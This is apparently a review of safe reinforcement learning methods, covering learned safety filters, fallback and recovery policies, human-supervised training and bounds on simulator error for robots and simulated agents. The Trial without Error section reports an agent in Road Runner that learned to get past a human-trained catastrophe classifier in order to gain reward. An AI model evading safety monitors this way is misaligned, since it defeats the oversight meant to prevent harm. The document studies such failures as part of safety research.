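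A fallback policy can make an action less dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the agent to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. Those roads are much less dangerous with an expert ready to take the wheel. The paper argues that the critic in Recovery RL overestimates danger in the same way, because its estimates depend on a task policy that has not yet learned anything.

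The DEA-RRL method has the critic predict what happens if the fallback policy takes over immediately after the action. Ideally, the filter then blocks only actions that lead to dead ends, which are states from which every policy ends in failure, such as a car being too close to a wall to brake in time. The best fallback policy has, by definition, the lowest future cost of any policy. At the same threshold, a filter based on it therefore allows every action that a filter based on the task policy allows, and usually some others.

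Suppose the environment is deterministic, and let $H$ be the largest number of steps an agent can last in a dead end before failing. Under the best fallback policy, the future cost is 0 from a safe state and at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H-1}$ from a dead end. Blocking actions with a future cost of at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H}$ therefore keeps the agent out of dead ends without ruling out any other actions.

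Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, with episodes that end at the first violation. The three harder tasks ask a simulated robot (a simple point robot, a car or a four-legged "doggo") to reach goals without entering hazardous areas:

| Task | No safety method: return / training violations | Recovery RL: return / training violations | DEA-RRL: return / training violations |
|---|---|---|---|
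| Point robot | 12.6 / 12,375 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
| Car | 16.7 / 14,850 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| Doggo | 17.0 / 31,450 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

For the point robot and the car, removing the pessimism recovers nearly all the reward that Recovery RL lost and also reduces violations. For the doggo, DEA-RRL gets the same reward as Recovery RL but has more violations.

Because the critic doesn't depend on the task policy, Zhang and colleagues could also attach it, unchanged, to agents trained without any safety method. For the point robot, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 75% to zero, but it also lowered the return from 12.6 to 10.6. The doggo became almost perfectly safe too, but the fallback policy controlled 78% of its steps.

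These figures leave out the first phase, which used two million recorded steps, half from an unconstrained agent's training and half from random actions. Leaving those steps out is reasonable if accidents in the simulator have no consequences. But the data came from the same simulated environments as the tests, so the critic was never tested in an unfamiliar one.

Westley and Rens, in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (2025), use the same optimistic assumption in a simpler method called ViGIS. The first phase produces a table of the acceptable actions in each state. In the second phase, any ordinary algorithm learns the reward using only those actions. One version calculates the table from known transition probabilities and looks one step ahead. The other learns the table by trial and error, without any reward, and assumes that the agent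 will choose the safest available action from the next state onwards.

In the main test, a taxi drives on a 10-by-10 grid, slips sideways on a fifth of its moves and has to avoid cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. It had 0.71 violations per trial with the calculated table, 0.20 with the learned one and 1.51 with an older risk-averse algorithm. Ordinary learning earned far more reward than any of these methods. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart within set bounds, the learned version had 5.65 violations per trial, a fairly modest improvement on the ordinary agent's 7.92.

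With the calculated table, all the taxi's violations happened in two corners where no action was acceptable. Standing still there avoided violations completely, but someone would then have to move the taxi.

Westley and Rens argue for splitting the two phases between simulation and the real site, rather than running both in simulation, because rewards learned on site would be more accurate. Their experiments can't confirm this, since both phases take place in the same simulated world.

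Relying on a rescue also creates problems. In a random environment, the critic estimates the risk of taking one action and then being rescued. If the agent takes another slightly risky action instead, the risks add up even though no single action crosses the threshold. The critic's training data may also include few of the actions it has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. A policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag, so a critic trained on its data has hardly any examples of what happens when a task policy drags the bag along the table. Removing reckless behaviour from the data corrects the critic's pessimism, but it can also remove actions that the new task requires.

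The fallback policy can also fail. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the fallback policy for a simulated four-legged robot was unreliable because its training reward penalised the forceful movements the robot needs to regain its balance. Such problems can be detected with little computation before task training begins, by putting the fallback policy into states where the robot is about to fail and counting how often the policy prevents the failure. For a simulated two-legged walker, this success rate predicted how well the fallback policy would work during task training, while the return from the policy's own training did not.

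### A person as the first filter

All of these methods learn from failures that somebody allowed to happen. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person instead watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours, blocking any action that would cause a catastrophe and substituting a safe one. A classifier then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. Because it learned from catastrophes that the agent attempted but never caused, it could be trained in the task environment itself.

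In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong classifier still worked when Saunders and colleagues attached it to an agent they had trained to seek out the catastrophe.

Road Runner, in which the player flees from a coyote, was harder. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy level and score more points, so the agent could earn more reward by getting past the classifier. After 16 million frames, it found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier failed to recognise the approaching death. The coverage assumption failed because reward learning had pushed the agent towards states where the safety estimate was wrong. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes and retrained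 the classifier, which reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight.

They also tried replacing the block with a large penalty, but the penalised agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because an agent that had avoided catastrophes for long enough forgot how to avoid them and had to relearn by causing more. A separate filter doesn't have this problem if it stays fixed, but it might if it keeps learning. This is presumably why the critic in *FAITH* (2026) draws on a large store of old unsafe experience as it trains alongside a task policy that sees only reward.

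The main obstacle to using people is their time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per decision, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempt. For Pong, this gives $0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$, or about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned some caution would attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and the same job would take 110 days. Oversight is thus cheapest while the agent is at its most reckless, which is an argument for doing it early, and perhaps for first training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, as Saunders and colleagues suggest.

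*UniIntervene++* (2026) reduces the person's role further. A learned agent decides when to interrupt the robot, which correction to make and when to hand back control, and the person has to step in only if the agent fails.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar states and real robots

Newer experiments support the idea that safety knowledge can transfer between tasks, but they also show that results depend heavily on the first phase. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents that transferred safety knowledge from a button-pressing task in Safety Gym to a goal-reaching one met their constraints sooner than agents that started from scratch, even when the transferred knowledge stayed frozen. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the number of mistakes varied widely with the pre-trained safety policy. One policy led to no mistakes in three training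 runs, and the worst led to more than 25.

The same experiments suggest a way to detect the problem. They used several critics, and in a typical failure the critics' estimates differed sharply just before the mistake, a sign that the training data included little like that situation. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) bases a filter on this kind of signal. Its critic outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it, and training penalises large errors more when this measure is high. The fallback policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence.

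This addresses SQRL's third assumption, since the filter no longer has to rely on the critic in unfamiliar states. Across two simulated tasks and a real robot that learned to insert a USB plug, the method had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than a filter that uses risk alone, and the highest final success rate. However, Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee, and they set the evidence threshold using the same kind of data the critic was trained on, so the filter could still miss a sufficiently unusual state.

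Li, Lei and colleagues report larger gains on real hardware in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026). Their robot arm pushes fragile objects, dodges a moving obstacle and plays a simple form of soccer. A model trained on recorded failures predicts whether the arm will fail in the next few steps, and a fallback policy takes over when it predicts a failure. The model and the fallback policy stay frozen while the task policy improves, because there are too few new failures to learn from. Failures that needed a person to intervene fell by 73%, and task performance rose by 11% on average.

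Li and colleagues also prove that filtering can speed up learning, but the proof assumes that safe actions yield more reward on average than risky ones. That assumption is plausible for a robot arm that breaks the object it is pushing, but false for the delivery robot, whose fast route is riskier and yields more reward.

How much a filter reduces reward seems to depend on details that are hard to foresee. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter on a simulated hand that turns various objects to a target position, the kind of task on which SQRL was overcautious. With a knife, a lightbulb and a wineglass, the filter prevented many drops and reduced success only slightly, but with a rubber duck it reduced success much more. The setting chosen for the real hand trades some of the protection for more success.

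If the agent can always reach a state known to be safe, the filter can check that each action keeps such a state within reach, instead of relying only on a learned estimate of safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for a simulated car. One blocks actions according to a learned safety value, which greatly reduces violations during training but does not guarantee safety. The other predicts the next stretch of driving and allows an action only if the car could still stop within that stretch. This check is provably valid because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, but it requires an accurate prediction of the car's movement. It also depends on being able to stop safely, which a legged robot in mid-stride cannot do.

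Few of these tests transfer a critic from a simulator to a physical machine. One exception is *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), which describes a filter to keep the Unitree G1 humanoid robot from hitting obstacles. The critics and the fallback policy are first trained in simulation, which provides most of the failures, and then go through 50 more rounds of training on real-world data before the filter is used on the robot.

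## Learning a safe policy first and using it as a fallback

When a critic blocks an action, the agent needs another one to take. Recovery RL and DEA-RRL supply a fallback policy for this, but they depend on a critic to decide when to use it. In a related group of methods, the agent mainly transfers the safe policy itself to a new task. It first learns this policy, usually in a simulator, then keeps it as a fallback while training a second policy on the task's reward.

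### Training wheels for a four-legged robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's test of the idea on a real four-legged robot. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the robot is about to fall. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) compares the recovery policy to training wheels on a child's bicycle.

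The takeover rule uses a short list of bounds instead of a learned critic. On the simulated robot, the recovery policy takes over if the body's height leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.55 metres, or if the body tilts more than about 15 degrees, moves sideways too fast, or rolls too fast. The bounds are meant to mark states from which the recovery policy can still save the robot.

Deciding when to hand control back is harder. If the learner regains control as soon as the robot is back within the bounds, the robot may leave them again at once, and control then keeps switching between the two policies. The recovery policy therefore uses an approximate model of the robot's movement to predict the next few steps under the learner, and hands over control only if the robot would stay within the bounds. The learner also loses one point of reward for every step that the recovery policy controls.

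In the simulated "catwalk" task, where the robot walks with its feet close together, it fell 551 times during training without this look-ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead, or about a third of a second, reduced this to 204 falls, but the recovery policy acted nearly twice as often and the reward dropped from 1,517 to 1,433. Tightening the bounds was a worse trade-off, since the strictest version only reduced falls from 335 to 275 and more than halved the reward.

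On a real robot, the learner trained on an energy-saving walk for 45 minutes and the catwalk for 29 minutes without a fall. The energy-saving walk used 34% less energy than the robot's standard gait. Balancing on two diagonal legs was much harder, and the robot fell four times in 28 minutes even though the learner had already trained in simulation. The recovery policy's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost zero for the energy-saving walk, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for balancing.

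Yang and colleagues at Google also tried Recovery RL's critic, trained in simulation, on the real catwalk task. Neither the critic nor the hand-set bounds led to a fall in the first round of training, but the fallback policy controlled 75.6% of the steps with the critic, compared with 6.8% with the bounds. The critic had learned from a policy that sought out falls, which probably explains why it overestimated the risk. This is only one round of one task, but direct comparisons on hardware are rare.

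Only part of the robot's safety came from the simulator. The researchers trained a neural network as the recovery policy, but a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better on the real robot, possibly because it had fewer parameters to get wrong. They adjusted the bounds while the real robot took random actions. The look-ahead needed too much computation for the hardware tests, so the recovery policy instead kept control for one second after taking over.

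### SaGui, a guide that learns only from costs

Google's recovery policy prevents falls by bringing the robot to a stable standstill, but this produces little experience that would help with a task. SaGui, short for "safe guide", is a method by Yang and colleagues (a different Yang from Google's) in which the safe policy also explores. It is the clearest example of separating safety learning from reward learning, because the guide is trained without the target task's reward.

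**Training the guide.** The guide learns in a controlled environment that supplies costs, using a Lagrangian method to stay within the cost limit. An agent with no reward could meet any limit by standing still, so the guide gets a bonus for random actions and another for the distance it moves in each step:

$$r^{\delta}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s_t, s_{t+1})\bigr],$$

where $\delta$ measures the distance between two states. Yang and colleagues intend this as a bonus for novelty, though strictly speaking it rewards movement, and a robot driving in circles would collect it too. They concede that it does not explicitly promote exploration. It still helped in practice. A guide with only the randomness bonus was safe but covered less ground, and its students needed more experience to find good policies.

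**Training the student.** The target task needs a new policy, the student, because the guide cannot perceive things such as the position of the goal. A mapping $\Xi$ removes this information from each state so that the guide can still say how it would act there. The student then maximises

$$r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}\bigl(a_t \mid \Xi(s_t)\bigr),$$

together with a bonus for randomness. The logarithm is a penalty for actions that the guide would be unlikely to choose. An action that the guide takes half the time costs the student $0.69\beta$, and one that it takes 1% of the time costs $4.6\beta$.

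The weight $\beta$ is the same one the Lagrangian method puts on cost. It rises while the student's estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls once the student is safe. This pulls an unsafe student strongly towards the guide and leaves a safe one freer to learn the task. The student learned more slowly when Yang and colleagues used a fixed weight or one that declined on a schedule.

Yang and colleagues try two rules for choosing whether the guide or the student acts. Under "linear decay", the guide acts most of the time at first, and the student gradually takes over. Under "control-switch", the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over after the first cost and stays in control until the episode ends.

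Either way, the student learns partly from actions that the guide chose. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each step by the student's probability of taking that action divided by the acting policy's probability of taking it. It keeps this ratio between 0.1 and 2, because extreme weights would make learning unstable.

Control-switch reacts to harm instead of preventing it. This weakness is acceptable in the experiments, where the limits allow a total cost of 5, 8 or 25 over 1,000 steps and an unsafe step costs 1. The method would be little use for a delivery robot whose first unsafe action could injure a cyclist.

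### Would a real simulator satisfy the transfer theorem?

Yang and colleagues' proof that a safe policy stays safe when it moves from the controlled environment (the source task) to the target task rests on three assumptions. Both tasks have the same actions, the source task's cost limit is no higher than the target's, and $\Xi$ preserves cost values. If it turns two target states into the same source state, every action must have the same expected future cost in both, whatever policy the agent follows. For the guide, this gives

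$$Q_c^{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_c^{\text{source}}\bigl(\Xi(s),a\bigr) \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}} .$$

The equality holds because the source task is derived from the target task by averaging costs and transition probabilities over the target states that $\Xi$ merges. In the experiments, $\Xi$ removes only the sensor readings that locate the goal, so the guide trains with the same robot, floor and hazards as the student.

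Taken literally, the condition on $\Xi$ fails even there. Two states can differ only in the position of the goal, with a hazard between the agent and the goal in just one of them. A student that drives straight for the goal has a higher future cost in that state, although $\Xi$ merges the two. The theorem doesn't need the condition for policies like this, since the guide can't observe the goal. It is enough that merged states have the same costs and the same probabilities of leading to each source state.

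A real simulator would not satisfy even this weaker condition, because engineers build it from equations and measurements, not by averaging over the real world's transition probabilities. Small errors can matter a lot. Suppose that a guide never incurs any cost in simulation, but that at each step on the real floor it has a 0.1% chance of skidding into a hazard and getting stuck there, at a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected cost $V$ before the skid satisfies

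$$V = 0.99\,\bigl(0.001 \cdot 100 + 0.999\,V\bigr),$$

which gives $V \approx 9$. That is above two of the three limits in the experiments.

This example is close to the worst case, and many simulator errors would do less damage. If an engineer knew that the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most $\Delta$, they could repair the argument by training the guide with a limit of $d_{\text{target}} - \Delta$. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find $\Delta$, and in the example a limit of 8 would rule out every guide.

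Nor does the theorem cover the student or the mixture of the two policies that acts during training. Their safety rests on the experiments.

### Measuring safe transfer

Researchers who study transfer usually ask how much sooner an agent earns a high reward. Yang and colleagues also ask how much sooner it becomes safe. They define four measures, two for safety and two for return, each of which compares an agent that has prior knowledge with one that learns from scratch:

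- The *safety jump-start* is how much closer the agent's expected cost is to the limit in the first episodes.
- The *time to safety* is how much less experience the agent needs before it meets the limit.
- The *return jump-start* is how much higher its return is at the start.
- The *time to optimum* is how much less experience it needs to reach the best performance.

Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent that learns from scratch starts with an expected cost of 60. If the guided agent starts at 35, its safety jump-start is 25. If it starts at 20, its jump-start is 35, not 40, because going below the limit earns no extra credit. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, prioritizes safety and uses the return measures only to compare agents that never violate the constraint.

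The main tests use three Safety Gym tasks of increasing difficulty, from one fixed hazard to eight that move between episodes. SaGui with control-switch stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all three. Two standard constrained algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early in training and never became safe in the hardest task. By these measures, SaGui achieved the largest possible safety jump-start.

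EGPO was the only method besides SaGui that was safe throughout training, and it had help from an expert that already knew the target task. SaGui had no such expert but soon found policies that performed about as well. EGPO's learner also failed to become safe without its expert, whereas SaGui's student could eventually act alone.

In SaGui's comparisons, giving an ordinary agent a pre-trained policy as its starting point brought little benefit and sometimes did harm, because the agent adapted poorly to the new reward. Letting only the guide act kept training safe, but the student failed to learn a policy that was both safe and good. When only the student acted, it violated the constraints early on but ended with a good policy. Linear decay was unsafe on the two harder tasks, probably because the student got too little experience of its own at the start.

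Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training out of these comparisons. They argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so the training it needs is spread across them. That's reasonable for a robot manufacturer, but less so for someone with a single task.

### SOOPER and the running cost

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues used for their race car, tries to switch to the safe policy before the limit is exceeded. It starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. In the simulator version, the prior learns from both cost and reward, with extra caution to allow for simulator errors. SOOPER therefore separates the two signals less cleanly than SaGui, and real experience improves an existing reward estimate.

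Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

$$\Phi_t = \underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k}_{\text{cost so far}} + \;\gamma^t\, \hat{Q}_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The estimate $\hat{Q}_c$ assumes that the agent takes action $a_t$ and that the prior chooses every action after that. It also includes a penalty for uncertainty at every step. If $\Phi_t$ is below the limit $d$, the task policy acts. Otherwise, the prior takes over for the rest of the episode.

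Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2. If an action has an expected future cost of 1.5 and an uncertainty penalty of 1, the total is 4.5, so the agent may take it. In a less familiar state, the same action might have a penalty of 2, which raises the total to 5.5, so the agent uses the prior policy instead. If later data reduce that penalty to 1, the agent may take the action there too.

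**Practising in a learned model.** SOOPER trains the task policy mostly in a dynamics model fitted to real data. An episode in the model ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that point. If the prior would earn 40 and the task policy can find a permitted route that earns 60, the task policy learns to take that route.

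Ending episodes early turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, because the cost limit only affects when episodes end. The exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the dynamics, is added to the reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the policy kept incurring high costs because it was trained without any signal that the prior would interrupt it. In another variant, the policy learned directly from costs but kept the same switching rule. It stayed safe but learned more slowly, which suggests that the switching rule keeps the agent safe and the early endings help it learn to earn reward.

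### What SOOPER guarantees

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Its main assumptions are that:

1. The real dynamics are smooth, with known bounds on how smooth they are, and random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
2. The learned model is well calibrated, so the real dynamics always lie within its margins of uncertainty.
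3. The prior meets the limit in every environment that the agent initially considers possible, including the real one. From any state, its future cost is also no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit.

If actions have predictable outcomes, every permitted action leaves enough of the limit for the prior to finish the episode, so the agent can always switch to the prior without exceeding the limit.

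Chance makes this more difficult, because the running total includes costs that have occurred but not risks that led to no cost. Suppose the limit is 1 and an action has a 50% chance of a cost of 1.8. Its expected cost is 0.9, so the rule permits it. If the agent is lucky, its running total is still zero, and the rule permits the same gamble again. If we ignore discounting and assume that the prior adds no cost, the expected total is $0.9 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9 = 1.35$, which exceeds the limit. The proof does not appear to account for this, because it treats the time of the switch as fixed, although the switch depends on whether the first gamble failed. A limit on total risk would have to count the first gamble even if it led to no cost.

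The other theorem concerns regret, which is the difference between the return of the best safe policy and the return that the agent actually earns. Summed over $N$ episodes, it satisfies

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\bigl(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\bigr),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, running four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average regret. In fact it grows with $N$, and if it grew as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound would no longer imply that the average regret disappears. The result is most useful when the dynamics are very smooth, since $\Gamma$ then grows slowly.

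Earlier methods of this kind usually explored without the reward first and then learned the task. They could guarantee a good final policy, but performance during training could be arbitrarily bad. SOOPER's bound covers all of training, which matters when a robot has to do useful work while it learns.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained priors under altered dynamics for five simulated tasks and then continued training under the true dynamics. On every task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and matched or beat every other method that did. Most of the tasks change only a few numbers, such as pole length or motor strength. The simulated race car is a tougher test because its prior was trained in a model that leaves out how the tyres interact with the ground, while SOOPER then trained in a model that includes this.

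The real race car, which roughly doubled its prior's reward, had to reach a goal behind three obstacles while receiving 60 commands per second, with delays in its motors and position measurements. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times. SOOPER also respected the limit when the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator, and the reward again improved. (The cost of hitting an obstacle depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counts for much less than a crash.)

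A good prior also speeds up learning. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, which made the goal much harder to find by chance. Agents that learned their task policy from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes. Agents that started from a policy trained on the larger goal did succeed, and SOOPER, which also used that policy as its fallback, learned faster than a similar agent whose fallback was to brake.

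SOOPER worked with both more and less cautious priors, and with non-normal random noise in its commands. It was more sensitive to the size of the exploration bonus. A bonus that was too small left the agent stuck near its prior, and one that was too large made it waste episodes on exploration.

These experiments measure uncertainty by how much the neural networks in a group disagree. The networks can all be wrong in the same way, so the algorithm does not ensure that the assumption of good calibration holds in practice. For example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes models of a four-legged robot built from 10,000 recorded rows of data that contained no falls. At most 0.2% of episodes in the models ended in a fall, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes when tested in physics. Adding a penalty for uncertainty was not enough, since one policy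 then stood still and another fell every time.

SOOPER has less of this problem because it keeps collecting data and can rely on a prior. But the better it works, the fewer failures its data contain, so it too has to detect dangers that are rare or absent in its data.

### Fallback policies compared with failure predictors

The methods differ most in when they switch:

| Method | The fallback policy takes over when | The task policy regains control |
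|---|---|---|
| SaGui, control-switch | The first cost occurs | In the next episode |
| Recovery RL | A critic rates the proposed action as too risky | When a proposed action is acceptable |
| Google's robot | Height, tilt or speed leaves the set bounds | When a forecast looks safe, or after one second on hardware |
| SOOPER | The cost so far plus the estimated future cost reaches the limit | In the next episode |

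Returning control to the task policy early gives it more experience, but safety is easier to analyse if the prior keeps control until the next episode. SOOPER's proof depends on this, so a robot that works without separate episodes would need a different rule.

A failure predictor has to be accurate for every action the task policy might propose, including actions in states that neither policy has visited, while a fallback policy only has to act well in the states where it takes over. The fallback policy has to choose which way to step, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability of a fall. It can also correct for some simulator errors as it runs, because it responds to the robot's tilt, whereas a predictor has to forecast the outcome in advance. This may partly explain why Google's simulation-tuned controller was useful on the real robot while the simulation-trained critic was far too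 cautious.

A fallback policy is more demanding than a predictor in other ways. It works only if a safe course of action exists and the policy can carry it out from states close to failure, whereas a predictor can learn from examples of failure without learning how to prevent it. Practising these recoveries on a real robot is dangerous, so Shithil and Liu train their policy on recordings and keep it close to demonstrated corrections.

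A fallback policy also doesn't remove the need for prediction, because some rule has to trigger it. SaGui avoids prediction only by accepting the first violation, and Google's bounds are based on what engineers know about balance. SOOPER uses a critic, but its estimates are easier to learn than those in SQRL and Recovery RL, because it estimates the cost of one action followed by a fixed prior policy, while their critics have to track a task policy that changes as it learns.

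### When the fallback policy is itself unsafe

A fallback policy helps only if it fails less often than the task policy would from the same states. In *SafeExplorer*, the fallback policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed in 8.7% of its interventions. At that rate, it prevents most of the falls if 50% of those situations would otherwise have ended in one, but causes more falls than it prevents if only 5% would have. The same fallback policy can therefore reduce falls early in training and increase them later, once the task policy has improved.

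SafeExplorer allows for this by starting with a small region in which the task policy may act and widening it as training proceeds. The four-legged robot fell 43 times less often during training than with an ordinary algorithm, even though its fallback policy was unreliable. A simpler simulated runner with a reliable fallback policy fell 255 times less often.

Interventions can also distort what the task policy learns. Many algorithms assume that the policy they are improving chose all the actions in the data, which is false whenever the fallback policy acts. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the direct update, though the policy still learns from how the episode turned out. It separately trains the task policy to imitate the fallback policy, but only on successful rescues. This imitation added about 2,500 points of reward for the four-legged robot and slightly reduced the reward for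 the simpler runner.

SOOPER does not handle an unsafe prior well. If real data show that the prior's expected cost is above the limit, every action fails the test, and the rule still switches to the prior. A person or an emergency stop would then have to intervene, assuming that stopping is safe. If the model is badly calibrated, the problem may not show up in the data at all.

An operator can reduce this danger by keeping a policy that already works on the real system and checking every replacement against it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a method called Dejavu that does this. While the existing policy keeps running, Dejavu uses records of its behavior to estimate the cost of a candidate trained in simulation, giving more weight to actions that the candidate would take more often than the existing policy does. A statistical test then decides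 whether to deploy the candidate. With high probability, every policy Dejavu approves is safe, no matter how many updates there are or how inaccurate the simulator is.

The records have to include the behaviour being evaluated, though. If a delivery robot takes the fast route on 1% of its trips, 10,000 trips contain about 100 on that route and about five collisions. When evaluating a candidate that takes the fast route one time in three, each of those 100 trips would count about 33 times, so the estimate would depend heavily on those few collisions. If the existing policy never takes the fast route, its records can't show that the candidate is safe. Dejavu also has to start with a policy that is safe on the real system, and a simulator can't guarantee one.

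## Keeping constraints satisfied when the simulator is wrong

When a policy trained in a simulator is first moved to a real machine, there is no real data to show whether it is safe. Its true expected cost differs from the simulated one by an unknown amount. Engineers can train the policy with a safety margin large enough to cover that difference, or they can check the policy against real data before it takes control, which requires a safe controller to run the machine in the meantime.

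### One wrong collision rate

The simulator puts the collision rate on the fast route at 3% of trips, when the real rate is 5%. So the delivery robot takes that route 60% of the time and collides on 3.2% of real trips, which is above the 2% limit.

The size of the error depends on the policy. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, the simulator underestimates its collision rate by $0.02\,p$. At $p = 1/3$, the best choice for the real streets, the simulator would be wrong by 0.67 percentage points. At $p = 0.6$, it is wrong by 1.2 points. Training nearly doubled the error because the simulator makes the fast route look safer than it is.

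Lowering the simulated limit to 1.33% would bring the real collision rate back to 2%, but only an engineer who already knew the true rate could pick that number.

### The simulation lemma

The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, but most agents make hundreds or thousands per episode, and the simulator can be wrong at every one. The simulation lemma bounds the total effect of these errors. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* uses the lemma and attributes it to Kearns and Singh (2002).

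Suppose a fixed policy runs in two environments, the real one and a simulator, with the same costs and starting states. Let $P$ be the real dynamics and $\hat P$ the simulator's. Let $C$ and $\hat C$ be the policy's expected discounted total cost under $P$ and $\hat P$, and let $V(s)$ be its expected future cost from state $s$ in the real environment.

Now imagine a hybrid run in which the simulator produces the first $k$ transitions and reality produces the rest. With $k = 0$ the expected cost is $C$, and as $k$ grows it approaches $\hat C$. The hybrids for $k$ and $k+1$ differ in a single transition. Both follow the simulator as far as state $s_k$ and action $a_k$. One then takes its next state from reality and the other from the simulator, and after that both follow reality. That one transition changes the expected future cost by

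$$g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\bigl[V(s')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\bigl[V(s')\bigr].$$

Adding up the differences between neighbouring hybrids gives an exact result:

$$C - \hat C = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\bigl[g(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

To turn this into a bound, suppose that no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, so $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most $\varepsilon$. (This largest difference is the total variation distance.) Then $g$ is at most $\varepsilon\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and

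$$\bigl|\,C - \hat C\,\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the starting states also differ, by at most $\varepsilon_0$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_0\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because it limits both how many steps the simulator can get wrong and how long the consequences of one wrong transition can last. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two together multiply the one-step error by 9,900, so an error of 0.1% can add a cost of 9.9 when each step costs at most 1. The robot that had a 0.1% chance per step of skidding into a hazard and staying there comes close to this, with a real cost of about 9 and a simulated cost of zero.

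The exact version is more encouraging because it counts an error only in states that the policy visits, and only if the error changes future cost. A simulator can get the colour of the pavement wrong, or the physics of a staircase that the robot never climbs, without affecting the total. The lemma also averages over states visited in the simulator, not on the real system, so engineers can at least find out in advance where errors would matter. For the delivery robot, the sum has one term. The robot takes the misjudged route 60% of the time, the collision probability there is wrong by 2 points, and a collision has a cost of 1, so the result is again 1.2 points.

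The same derivation works for rewards. In both cases, the difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ can't be determined from the simulator alone, because it compares the simulator with reality.

### A simulator error that engineers can measure

Sometimes the main error comes from a simplification the engineers chose, and they may be able to measure it. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors that moves sideways by tilting. To reduce computation, the training model leaves out the rotation, so the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full system, a conventional low-level controller has to turn the drone to the commanded angle, and the drone's tilt lags behind the command.

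Their theorem says that the drone stays in the safe region for the whole flight with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-k}\,\bigl(e_0 + b\,D\bigr).$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed in training, and $L$ is how strongly a wrong tilt affects the drone's motion. For the controller, $k$ is the fraction of the tracking error left after each step, and $b$ is the error that a change of command adds. The initial error is $e_0$, and $D$ is the total change in the commands over the flight. A controller that removes half of the error at each step gives $1/(1-k) = 2$, while one that removes a tenth gives 10. Like the proof of the simulation lemma, the proof bounds the mismatch at one step and adds up the steps.

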